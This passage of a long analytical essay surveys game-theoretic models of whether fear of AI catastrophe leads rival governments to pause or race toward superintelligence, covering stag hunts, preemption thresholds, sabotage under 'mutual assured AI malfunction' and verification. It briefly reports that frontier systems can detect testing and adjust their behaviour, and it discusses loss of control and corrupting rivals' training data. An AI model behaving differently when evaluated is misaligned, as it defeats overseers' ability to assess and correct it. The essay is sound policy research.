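| 15% | Pauses | 50% | 0% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| 15% | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% | 42.5% | 15% |
| 30% | Pauses | 50% | 0% | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| 30% | Races | 4.7% | 28.6% | 35% | 30% |

At a 15% risk, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points. It therefore pauses only if it considers a catastrophe more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, so the ratio has to exceed about 8.9. Between those two ratios, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

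Doubling the risk from 15% to 30% makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, because the cooperation threshold falls to about 0.6. But pausing alone becomes much harder to justify, because the unilateral threshold rises to about 21. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10 times the value of the prize, a government whose rival is racing would pause at a 15% risk but race at 30%.

This odd result arises because the model ties more risk to more speed. A state that accepts a 30% risk has cut more corners than one that accepts 15%, so it is faster. Its chance of beating a paused rival rises from 82% to 95%, which leaves a state that pauses alone little hope of winning with a safe AI. That may be right for two governments that decide to take more risks, but not for a leader who reads a worrying report and concludes that the existing programme is twice as dangerous as they had thought, because the programme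 is no faster than before. Doubling the risk while keeping speed the same gives a better estimate of the effect of changing beliefs, and both thresholds then fall, to about 0.3 and 3.1.

Lower stakes between the rivals also help. At a 15% risk, reducing the first-mover advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

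A large lead can make a mutual pause more or less likely. Suppose one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both behaved alike, with the risk at 15% and W and σ at their original values. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as the prize is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. If it is four times as bad, the laggard prefers to pause too, and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. Equal rivals facing a catastrophe that bad would still be in a stag hunt and would have to trust each other to pause.

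Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is already influencing policy, a historical claim that their model cannot establish. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the same work, they say they aim to show that a pause isn't necessarily against a state's interests, not to predict one. They accept that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even when both states want one.

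### When the rivals disagree about the danger

In the LessWrong, RAND and Roussel models, both states have the same view of the danger. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both list this as a limitation, and it may be the most important one for predicting what governments will do.

Suppose the American government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the Chinese government puts it at 5%. With the stakes in the LessWrong model, Washington would pause if Beijing did, but Beijing would race either way. Washington can work this out, so it races too. The only equilibrium is a mutual race, as if both governments had put the risk at 5%. Raising the American estimate from 20% to 50% would change nothing, but raising the Chinese estimate from 5% to 15% would turn the race into a stag hunt.

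A mutual pause therefore depends on the less worried government. The same holds if the two agree about the probability but value the outcomes differently. If Washington thinks a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning is good and Beijing thinks it would be only 4 times as bad, their thresholds are 10% and 20%. If both put the risk at 15%, Washington would prefer to pause and Beijing would not.

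Each government also has to know what the other believes. If both put the risk at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, both will race, even though each would rather pause if the other did. Public statements may not correct the mistake. In the LessWrong model with the risk at 20%, a state that intends to race gets −1 if its rival pauses and −1.8 if its rival races, so it has a reason to exaggerate its fears and promise restraint. This makes it hard for a government that really is afraid to prove it by saying so.

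The LessWrong essay argues that most of the people with authority over AI already take the danger seriously enough for a mutual pause to be feasible. Most of its evidence comes from the heads of Western AI companies, including Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10% or more. Their views are weak evidence of whether the American and Chinese governments take the danger as seriously, and a mutual pause between states would depend on those governments.

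There is also reason to doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear intent on such a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, cites research that found no support for a Chinese AGI race in public rhetoric or evidence about investment. But the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, has pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambitions may differ from the Chinese government's, but an American official would find the company's plan hard to ignore.

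If China is not racing, racing makes sense for the United States only in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, both do best when neither races, and an American race could destroy that equilibrium by persuading China to start. *Against racing to AGI* warns that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling in this way.

### What the models leave out

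All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also competing to stay in power, with presidential elections every four years, and may prefer a short-term success to the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. In practice, a government might want to pause but be unable to make its companies comply, or it might hear about the danger mainly from companies that want to continue.

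A pause may also need more than two governments. If it needs three, all three must take part, and each government's confidence that all its rivals will pause falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. A government that is 60% sure each of two rivals will pause is only 36% sure that both will, if they decide independently.

In the models, the size of the first-mover advantage is also independent of the size of the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the two rise together, because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. If so, an official who expects an enormous first-mover advantage should also expect a high p(doom). In the RAND model, doubling both the first-mover advantage and the shared cost does not change the choice between racing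 and restraint.

People may not weigh danger as carefully as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

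Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development equally often, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were much more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. This is roughly how people would behave in a stag hunt. But the researchers found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their preregistered predictions.

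The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% risk is weak evidence against the models, because a player's decision changes only when the risk crosses a threshold, and both figures may lie on the same side of it. The experiment also can't show how people respond when a rival's recklessness could kill them too, because an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it.

Finally, in the one-shot models, each government chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Real governments could pause for a month, watch their rival and start again if it kept building. That makes a pause less risky than these payoffs imply, but only for a government that could detect cheating in time and catch up afterwards.

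## Why greater danger can leave a race unchanged or speed it up

Fear of catastrophe can hold two rivals back only if each thinks the other might hold back too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) considers two states that are already racing, each of which expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't do so first. Tan concludes that the size of the potential disaster then has no effect on what they do.

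### How the shared loss cancels out

The first state to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI that works as intended.
- π is the probability that it does, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − π.
- S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.
- D is what each state loses in a catastrophe, whichever of them causes it.
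- I is what the leader invests.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The follower's expected payoff is SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, because a state that stays out suffers the catastrophe as well. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. A state therefore prefers leading to following once V exceeds

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π).

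Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and D does not appear in it. A state with no rival to worry about would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. It would deploy only once V exceeds the survival threshold,

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose the investment is 1, the winner takes everything and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The two thresholds are then:

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
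|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 12.2 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V is 2.5 and D is 100, leading is worth −8.75 and following −10. If D is only 10, leading is worth 0.25 and following −1. The advantage of leading is 1.25 in both cases, so a larger loss makes the race more wasteful without making either state less willing to race.

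The logic is the same as in the earlier models when a rival was certain to race. Tan's result concerns how bad a catastrophe would be, not how likely it is, though he summarizes it as "higher catastrophic risk does not deter the race". A higher probability of catastrophe raises the preemption threshold, from 1.11 at 10% to 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. A state that values AGI at 2.5 would stop wanting to deploy once the probability passed 60%.

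The state would stop because a higher chance of catastrophe makes it less likely to get anything for its investment, not because it fears the harm. Its threshold would be the same if a failed AGI simply didn't work and harmed nobody. This effect almost disappears if the prize is large compared with the investment. A state that thinks AGI is worth 100 times what it costs would deploy until the chance of catastrophe reached 99%.

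Tan considers the model consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China sped up while researchers were warning of extinction. That is weak support, because both countries would have done the same if their leaders had never believed the warnings.

### When the safer builder races sooner

So far both states' systems are equally safe. Tan then supposes that a state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. With S at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

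π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The loss no longer cancels, because deploying first now changes the chance of catastrophe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It lowers the preemption threshold to (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self, so a state that fears disaster more will deploy sooner.

A government might give its own AGI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance, with an investment of 1. If the loss from a catastrophe is 5, the government's threshold is 0.56, about half of what it was when the two AGIs were equally safe. If the loss is 10, the threshold is zero. If the loss is 100, the government would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it, because it expects to lose 11 by going first and 20 by letting the rival go first.

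A higher p(doom) can have the same effect as a larger loss. If this government decides that AI is twice as dangerous no matter who has it, its estimates of the chance of catastrophe rise from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 40%. The gap between them doubles, and so does the saviour premium.

Both governments can believe that they are the safer builder, although at most one can be right. Tan's examples of this belief are Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the need to keep less careful or less democratic rivals from leading. These examples show that the motive exists among companies, but only suggest that governments may share it.

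Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the American government in 2024, arguing that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war before the United States finished, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. The paper finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control, and a lead would not make American AI any safer than China's if the government never intended to use the extra time for safety.

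Under Tan's formula, greater fear would instead hold back a government that thinks its rival is more careful. If it thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and the rival's 90%, its threshold rises from 2.5 to 13.75 when the harm from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 100. But few governments seem likely to admit, even privately, that a hostile power's AI programme is safer than their own.

### Nuclear deterrence and small disasters

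The prospect of a terrible shared loss has helped to stop nuclear powers from attacking each other. Tan replies that this doesn't contradict his argument, because a state that holds its fire in a nuclear standoff survives. Its payoff from waiting is zero, so only striking first risks the loss. For a first strike to be worthwhile, the value of success must exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. With the same numbers as before, raising the loss D from 10 to 100 raises this threshold from 2.2 to 12.2.

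In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition" of the AI race. Hunter Ash objects to AI treaties on the same basis. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but people who fear superintelligence think that building it is the same as using it.

*The Selfish Moratorium* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the nuclear comparison. A warhead mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner only through the enemy's response. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer directly, even without retaliation. This danger is the (1 − π)D in the leader's payoff. It can deter a state that would be safe if it held back, but not one that expects its rival to deploy anyway. Tan's nuclear formula is identical to his survival threshold when the winner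 takes everything. The important difference is therefore what a state expects to happen if it waits, and AI would resemble a nuclear standoff if both sides could be confident of a pause.

Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would lead governments to slow the race. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such an event might convince governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that loss cancels out when a government compares racing with holding back. If a government already believed it would build AI more safely than its rivals, the event could even make it speed up.

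This conclusion is too general, because a disaster also shows whose systems fail. Suppose again that a government rates its own AGI at 90% and its rival's at 80%, and that a catastrophe means a loss of 100. An accident in the rival's programme that lowered the rival's rating to 70% would double the saviour premium. An accident at home that lowered the government's own rating to 75% would make the premium negative and raise the threshold from below zero to 8. So even by Tan's formula, a government might slow down after its own accident and speed up after its rival's.

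Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs, and he proposes two ways to change them. The first is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. When a catastrophe costs 10, a one-third share would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. When a catastrophe costs 100, the follower would need 48%. The second is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. Both proposals are harder to apply to states than to companies, because there is no higher authority to collect a deposit from Washington or Beijing, and a state whose AI gave it complete dominance could refuse to share.

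### What if the rival might wait?

Tan says openly that he treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues studied a choice made before the race begins. It is easy to see how much depends on this by giving both states the option of waiting. Let them receive zero if neither deploys, and an even chance of being the leader if both rush. If V is 2.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, one state's expected payoffs are:

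| Loss from catastrophe | Both wait | It deploys alone | Rival deploys alone | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 0 | −8.75 | −10 | −9.38 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the loss is 10. It becomes a stag hunt at 100, because waiting is then worth more than deploying if the rival also waits.

The suicide region, the range of conditions in which states race at an expected loss, is also the range in which the game is a stag hunt. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the region, while *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that it widens the range in which a mutual pause is stable. These findings describe the same result, and which description applies depends on whether the rival might still hold back.

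A state can do better by waiting even if its rival probably won't wait. With the loss from a catastrophe set at 100, waiting is better if the state thinks there is at least a 7% chance that its rival will wait too. With the loss set at 25, that chance must be at least 33%. Tan's prediction therefore holds only for governments that are almost certain their rival won't wait, and the worse the catastrophe, the more certain they must be.

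These figures make waiting look more attractive by treating defeat as harmless. Tan describes the loser of the race as losing its sovereignty, but his formula gives it a payoff of zero. If defeat were as bad as a catastrophe with a payoff of −100, a state would need to be 84% sure that its rival would wait before choosing to wait itself. Some officials may see defeat this way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

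Tan also assumes that holding back does not make the eventual AGI safer, which is odd because his model includes a formula in which safety improves with research time. The formula does not affect the choice between leading and following, since he compares the two at the same moment. But suppose that when one state holds back, its rival takes the opportunity to do more research, raising its AGI's chance of being safe from 90% to 95%. In Tan's formula, that takes 30% more research time than reaching 90% did. Going first now adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the disaster matters again, and a larger one now favours restraint. With V at 2.5, a state does better by holding back if the loss exceeds 25.

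A rival would not necessarily use the extra time this way. It might if it had been cutting corners only to stay ahead. But if it were days from deployment and determined to win, holding back would give it no extra time.

Tan's account is therefore most plausible near the end of a race, when both states have a system almost ready and neither believes the other will stop. He agrees that a state would go back to the survival threshold if monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. He adds that the same monitoring could set off a sprint later if it showed a lagging state that its rival was about to finish. The models of the choice states make before the race seem more relevant to a government deciding today whether to support a pause.

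### When danger is evidence of power

Fear could also speed up the race, even at this early stage. In the models, the value of winning stays constant as the danger rises, but one piece of evidence can change a government's view of both. If officials see an AI system break into a well-defended military network, they learn that such systems are dangerous and that they would make formidable weapons. This is why Aschenbrenner predicts that governments alarmed enough to worry about safety will race harder.

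Hendrycks and colleagues see the same difficulty in any agreement to stop once an AI shows hazardous abilities such as hacking or operating on its own. Armed forces want those abilities, so the test result meant to trigger the pause would also make the pause harder to accept.

In the LessWrong essay's game, a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a mutual pause becomes stable when p(doom) exceeds 10%. If a demonstration raises a government's estimate from 5% to 15% and nothing else changes, the government now prefers to pause if its rival does. But if the demonstration also triples the value the government places on winning, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, and the government still wants to race. Any increase of more than about 60% in the value of winning would cancel the effect of the warning.

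The effect weakens as the danger becomes more obvious. At a p(doom) of 50%, the value of winning would have to rise ninefold to cancel the warning.

The effect of greater danger also depends on what kind of evidence the government sees. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that frontier systems can often detect when somebody is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. This finding mostly concerns whether people can control such systems, and it gives a general little new reason to want one. A system that designs better missiles gives the general a clear reason to want it but reveals little about whether people can control it. Aschenbrenner's prediction is strongest if governments learn about AI mainly through demonstrations of its capabilities.

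### Could moderate alarm be worse than little or much?

Some supporters of slowing AI development use this to argue about how much governments should understand. In their view, safety is lowest when governments have a moderate understanding, and higher when they understand either less or more.

When officials know little about superintelligence, they treat AI as an ordinary industry. Worries about jobs, fraud or children's safety can then lead to rules that slow it down, much as public unease slowed genetically modified crops in Europe. As officials learn more, they come to see AI as the source of decisive power. They then fear China's AI rather than AI itself, and national security overrides the domestic worries. They become willing to stop only when they understand the subject well enough to conclude that nobody could safely control a superintelligence. A campaign to alarm governments could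 therefore make things worse if it convinced them that AI is powerful but not that it is uncontrollable.

The break-even formula can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe stays fixed at 9 units. A government that values AI's benefits at 0.1 units has a threshold of about 1%, so a 2% risk makes it cautious. If it later values the benefits at 1 unit and estimates the risk at 5%, its threshold rises to 10% and it goes ahead. If its risk estimate then rises to 20%, it becomes cautious again.

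The valley appears in this example because the government recognises the power of AI before it recognises the danger. If it had learned about the danger first, its willingness to pause would have risen steadily. A single scale of alarm can't show this effect of order because it combines two beliefs that can change separately. The argument is a conjecture about politics, and its supporters have not measured where any government stands on the curve.

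Indirect evidence suggests that Washington does not believe it is in a race for decisive power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in such a race would be unlikely to supply its rival. The paper also suggests that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the danger of losing control, but are less likely to start a war over it.

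### The case against racing on its own assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* responds to the view that governments will race to build superintelligence once they understand it. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about survival. It then argues that a government that believes in this advantage has strong reasons not to race.

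One reason is the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have cause to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways, and the paper finds a problem with each:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either.
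- The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would show up in energy use, construction and supply chains.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a related problem. If China can steal American research, the United States gains little from its effort, but blocking the theft gives China more reason to attack.

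The paper's other reasons concern what would happen if the project succeeded. As the previous section explained, the paper predicts that the risk of losing control would be highest when the military advantage is greatest. A system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it power over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

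The paper concludes from these dangers that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its illustration, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a mutual race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so, which is why the paper argues that verification could be far from perfect and still work. The 11% threshold depends on the value assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were 3 instead of 10, a state would need to think its rival at least 50% likely to hold back.

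The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10% risk. It would stop if it believed its own risk was above 20%, or if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%. In this example, a government will stop only if it fears AI enough or trusts its rival enough.

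This argument is an effective reply to anyone who favours racing because superintelligence would be decisive, but it is less effective as a prediction of what governments will do. A government could believe in the military advantage without following the argument through to war, loss of control and a possible coup, which is the position of a government in the valley. It could also consider the whole argument and reject one step, for example by deciding that China would never risk attacking a nuclear power's data centres.

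### Threatening the rival's project

A frightened government could also try to stop its rival by force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to do this and want to build a stable order around it. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival can dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may die if it fails. They therefore expect states to prepare to sabotage such projects, and each state to hesitate to start one because it expects the others to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

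The sabotage would begin covertly, with spies finding out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers would then corrupt training data or degrade a training run so that the finished system performed badly. The paper compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If that failed, a state could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre relies on. The next step would be missiles, and the last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

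Defending a data centre would be difficult. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

Sabotage lets a lagging state reduce the danger, so the shared loss does not cancel out here. Suppose a rival is about to deploy an AGI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and sabotage would stop it half the time. Sabotage then cuts the risk by five percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by 0.5 if a catastrophe is a loss of 10 and by 5 if it is a loss of 100. If the expected loss from retaliation is 2, only the state that fears the larger loss will attack. The wish to avoid defeat adds to the motive for sabotage in both cases.

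A higher p(doom) may therefore make a government more willing to halt frontier development in another country without making it more willing to halt its own. It may make a government more willing to do both if that government could reliably stop its rival, because pausing first would then be less risky. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. They reject a voluntary moratorium because they think states would break it unless it were backed by verification and the threat of force.

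Their plan needs each side to know which projects will provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that this is possible. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and existing tests of them are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and how close either is to a dangerous system. One side could also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already weakened it with a secret cyberattack.

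The threat may not be credible either. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined project, in which case deterrence would depend on one nuclear power's willingness to bomb another over work that still looked harmless. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb to retaliate with, but did not do it. The paper still argues that a government might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly. In war games cited by *The Manhattan Trap*, players who were losing an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader, although a simulated war carries no real risk for the players.

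Sabotage may also become less useful over time. Better algorithms could eventually let a state develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, and its rivals would then have no single data centre to attack.

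## Pausing when governments can watch and answer each other over time

A government can respond to a rival's AI project without attacking it, by holding back while the rival holds back and racing when the rival races. Most of the earlier models rule this out because each state chooses once and cannot react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers change speed at any moment and find that enough danger can make a permanent race unstable. The developers in their model are companies that maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

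### Racing ahead of safety research

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both companies face a hazard, or chance of disaster in each period, only when the leading company's capability exceeds the threshold. The hazard can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. An AI above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until the threshold reaches its capability.

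A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both companies race, each one's profits grow at α − β, but both are exposed to the hazard. If both keep pace with the threshold, the hazard disappears and profits grow at g(α − β), which is slower by (1 − g)(α − β).

Because the hazard can rise during the race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as the real one. With a discount rate of r, the two outcomes are worth these multiples of current profit:

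Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and λ = 0.9, so pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time. If it is 30 years, the companies discount the future by 10% a year and face a hazard of 3% a year, and pacing is worth 12 years of current profits and racing 10.3.

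Both companies would choose pacing if they could decide together. Whether either would slow down on its own is a separate question, which the paper answers by working out when racing and pacing are equilibria:

| Effective hazard | In the example, per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1.7% | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 1.7% to 3.3% | Racing or pacing |
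| Above (1 − g)α | Above 3.3% | Pacing only |

The lower limit is also the point at which pacing becomes the better joint outcome, because a company that races from the threshold can secure at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. If that value is higher than the value of pacing, no promise to pace will last.

Between the limits, the companies face something close to a stag hunt. At 3% a year, both prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced from the start.

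Above the upper limit, fear can make a mutual race unstable, which it could not do in most of the one-shot games. A company with a small lead can slow to the threshold speed and stay safe until its rival catches up. This reduces its growth by (1 − g)α. If the hazard is higher than that, the company is better off slowing down even against a rival that never does, so two companies that always race are no longer in equilibrium. Tan reached the opposite conclusion because, in his model, a state that holds back doesn't delay the danger at all.

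Faster safety research lowers both limits, because companies that keep pace with it give up less growth. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits in the example would fall to 0.3% and 0.7% a year. Stronger rivalry also lowers the first limit, because joint racing then brings less growth. If β were 1.5, meaning that a rival's progress did more damage, pacing would become possible at 0.8% a year. This may matter for two states that gain mainly at each other's expense.

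The companies also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies cared about the harm to everyone else, as a government presumably would.

But if capability is already far above the threshold, both companies prefer to race, because waiting for safety research would mean a long period of slow growth and continuing danger. In the example, with a constant hazard of 3% a year above the threshold, they would wait for safety research to catch up only if that took no more than about 3.7 years. On these assumptions, a government that became frightened only after AI was ten years ahead of safety research would keep developing it.

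### The threat of retaliation

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to many rounds. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or it doesn't and both countries collect the ordinary returns from improving AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if two cautious countries earn more from these returns than a country that accelerates alone. It is also easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the countries can then expect to collect the ordinary returns for more rounds.

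Retaliation can sustain restraint as well. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the earlier example, accelerating against a cautious rival was worth 20, so restraint was stable in a single-round game only if the shared cost exceeded 20. Suppose also that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and that ordinary returns are the same at either speed. A country that cheats gains the 20 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so cheating is worth 2 on average. Cheating also guarantees that both countries will eventually bear the shared cost. Restraint is therefore stable once that cost exceeds 2.

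If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 400, acceleration has to raise its probability by only 0.5 percentage points to make restraint stable. The single-round game requires 5 points, so governments' ability to respond to each other cuts the threshold by a factor of ten. This benefit shrinks as AGI gets closer. If AGI had a 60% chance of arriving in the next round, acceleration would have to add 3 percentage points.

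The arrangement also fails if the countries know which round will be the last. Neither can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. Since both will cheat then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the countries never cooperate.

A country can retaliate only against cheating it notices. The RAND report concludes that verification matters even more in repeated games than in single-round ones.

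### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies often use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A company can then race secretly for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company has a lead that the rival cannot close.

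Below the lower limit, governments cannot sustain pacing. Between the two limits, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper limit, they can sustain it however long the lag is, because slowing down is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formula gives 2.6 years at a hazard of 2% a year and 18 years at 3%. In a race where everything happened ten times as fast, these lags would be about 3 months and 22 months. Greater fear can therefore make up for a good deal of secrecy. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could also help by letting rivals learn about progress before deployment.

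Faster news is not always better, but it can help prevent a race to disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can stop only once and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, even in conditions where instant news would rule it out.

Faster news can do harm when each company suspects that the other will never stop. Two companies might agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it saw proof that the other had stopped. Quick detection strengthens this temptation because the wait for proof is short. In one of the paper's examples, each company thinks its rival is only about 8% likely to be the kind that would ever stop. If a race would bring disaster after ten years on average, they can still stop together when news takes more than about 23 years to arrive.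 When it takes between about 6 and 23 years, they race until disaster. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 6 years, because a reasonable rival will then follow soon enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues instead study information about how capable each state is. They compare races in which states know neither side's capabilities, only their own, or both sides'. Learning a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger if it reveals a wide gap, since neither side then gains much by cutting corners, but can increase the danger if it reveals a close race. On balance, knowing both sides' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, unless a slight advantage almost decides who wins. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capabilities, because a state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners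 would help.

The paper's historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force in the hope that the United States would give up competing. American officials could not check the claim and built missiles faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it.

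Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing whether it has stopped. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### A simulated pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a pause between a leading country and a follower. The simulation starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader reaches that end point in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own AI.

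Three quantities change over time. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Capability rises with the computing power that a country spends on research, and better AI speeds up the research. Safety knowledge also grows, and a year of that growth cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The hazard comes from using powerful systems and from training stronger ones, and a pause removes only the hazard from training.

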